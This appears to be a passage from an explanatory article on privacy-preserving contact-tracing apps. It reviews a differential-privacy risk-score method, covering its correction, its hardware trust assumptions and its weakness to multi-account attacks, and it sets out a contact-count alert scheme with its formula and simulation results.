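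In July 2026, the researchers added a correction to the paper. They had calculated the noise with a standard formula that is not valid for *ε* above 1. Recalculating the values of *ε* with a valid method moved some points in their main graph, but the corrected paper still reports the network's advantage at *ε* = 1. They had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the 2023 paper, and found similar results after correcting it. In a deployed app, an error like this could leave users with less protection than promised, and they could not notice it, because scores with too little noise look like any others. An app that relied on differential privacy would need an independent check of its calculations as well as its code.

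### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only what the app shows Mallory. Her phone still receives Bob's exact score, which it needs to calculate the product. Romijnders and colleagues assume that this calculation happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the phone's owner cannot look into. COVI's developers instead assumed that someone with a modified app could read everything their phone received. If they were right, Mallory could ignore the noisy score and read Bob's exact score. The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on the security of the hardware and on the companies that make it.

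The privacy guarantee can also weaken without a second meeting. A meeting stays in the calculation for 14 days, and the published algorithm draws new noise every time it calculates a score. Mallory could therefore get up to 14 readings that depend on the same meeting, which by the rule for repeated contacts could raise the total *ε* to 14. Reusing the same noise for a given day would reduce this problem, although Bob's score for that day may change as new evidence arrives.

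Mallory could also run many accounts at once, as in the hotel attack with ten copies of COVI. If 100 accounts each recorded Bob as their only contact, about 54 would show the highest risk if his score was 1, and about 44 if it was 0. Random variation is usually about 5 either way, so she would have fairly good evidence of his score after one meeting. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a group of attackers could learn more by repeatedly contacting the same person, and leaves this to further research. Until this problem is solved, the app would need another way to stop people from creating many accounts, and tying accounts to real identities would create a new privacy risk.

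The simulations assume that the system knows the complete contact graph, but real phones record meetings imperfectly over Bluetooth. The health service must also find the 10% of users with the highest scores without collecting everyone's score. Romijnders and colleagues assume that it could do this with encrypted or differentially private calculations, but they did not simulate either.

The least realistic assumption is that everyone uses the app. An earlier algorithm without the privacy guarantee worked with incomplete coverage, and *No Time to Waste* (Romijnders, 2023) presents it as needing only two to five short messages a day. Baker and colleagues found that at 60% adoption their methods still delayed the epidemic and lowered its peak, but performed much worse than at full adoption. They acknowledged that effective control would need more users than the deployed apps had.

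Privacy noise probably makes the effects of low adoption worse. At 20% adoption, somebody who meets 15 people a day has about three contacts who use the app. Hiding one of them takes as much noise as it would at higher adoption, but fewer other contacts contribute to the signal. A private score is therefore likely to need more users than an ordinary one. Better privacy might attract some of those users, but *ε* is much harder to explain than a promise not to record locations, and many Canadians did not believe that promise.

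### Alerts that use only the number of contacts

Diallo and Hecking (2025), in *Network-based proactive contact tracing*, avoid the problem by not using anybody's health data. Their app, tested only in simulations, would count how many people each user has recently been near and advise those with the highest counts to reduce their contacts, without trying to predict who is infected. Mallory's attack would reveal nothing about Bob's health, because meeting him raises her count by the same amount whether he is ill or not.

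The phone calculates the average number of contacts per hour over the past day, *r*, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = log(1 + *r*) / log(1 + *r*_max)

where *r*_max is the highest number that anybody is likely to have. The score never leaves the phone. Health officials publish a threshold, and everyone whose score reaches it gets advice such as "reduce your contacts by 25%". The threshold is

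*θ* = 1 − *λ*(*a* + *P*)

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here *a* is the recent growth in infections, *P* measures how many meetings between infectious and susceptible people are possible, and *λ* sets how strongly the system reacts.

Suppose infections have grown by 20%, 10% of people are infectious and 85% are susceptible. Then *a* is 0.2 and *P* is 4 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.34. With *λ* = 1, the threshold is 0.46. If *r*_max is 30, Alice's average of four contacts an hour gives her a score of 0.47, so she gets an alert. With *λ* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.73, so she doesn't get one.

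Diallo and Hecking tested this on records of real and simulated contacts. In a simulated community of 2,058 people over ten days, the most efficient settings lowered the peak by about 40% while removing about 20% of contacts. A 30-day version gave a similar ratio. Among 92 employees of a French public health institute, who had fewer and more evenly spread contacts, the peak fell only roughly in proportion to the contacts removed. Advising everyone to reduce their contacts, regardless of score, was the least efficient way to lower the peak.

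The simulations have several limitations. The researchers chose infection rates at which at least half the population would be infected at the same time without the app, a much faster epidemic than COVID-19 was in most places. They calculated the threshold from the true number of infections, but real officials would know only the number of reported cases. They also exempted people who had recovered, which a phone could not do without health information. They point out that many of the infections might only have been delayed until after the simulation ended.

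They did not compare their method with binary contact tracing, because test delays and warning thresholds vary so much between countries that they thought no comparison would apply generally. The results therefore don't show how much the alerts add to an app that already warns people after a positive test, which is what a health authority would most want to know.

Diallo and Hecking describe the method as an add-on that needs no new features from the Google-Apple system. This seems doubtful. The system hides received codes from apps, so apps could not count them without help from Google and Apple.

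The advice is fair in one sense, since the fifth of users with the most contacts bore between about 35% and 50% of the reduction. But many of these people would be nurses, cashiers and teachers, who cannot easily meet fewer people and would get the same advice day after day. Someone whose only contact is an infected housemate would get no alert. Warning that person still requires the housemate's phone to send information about the housemate's health.
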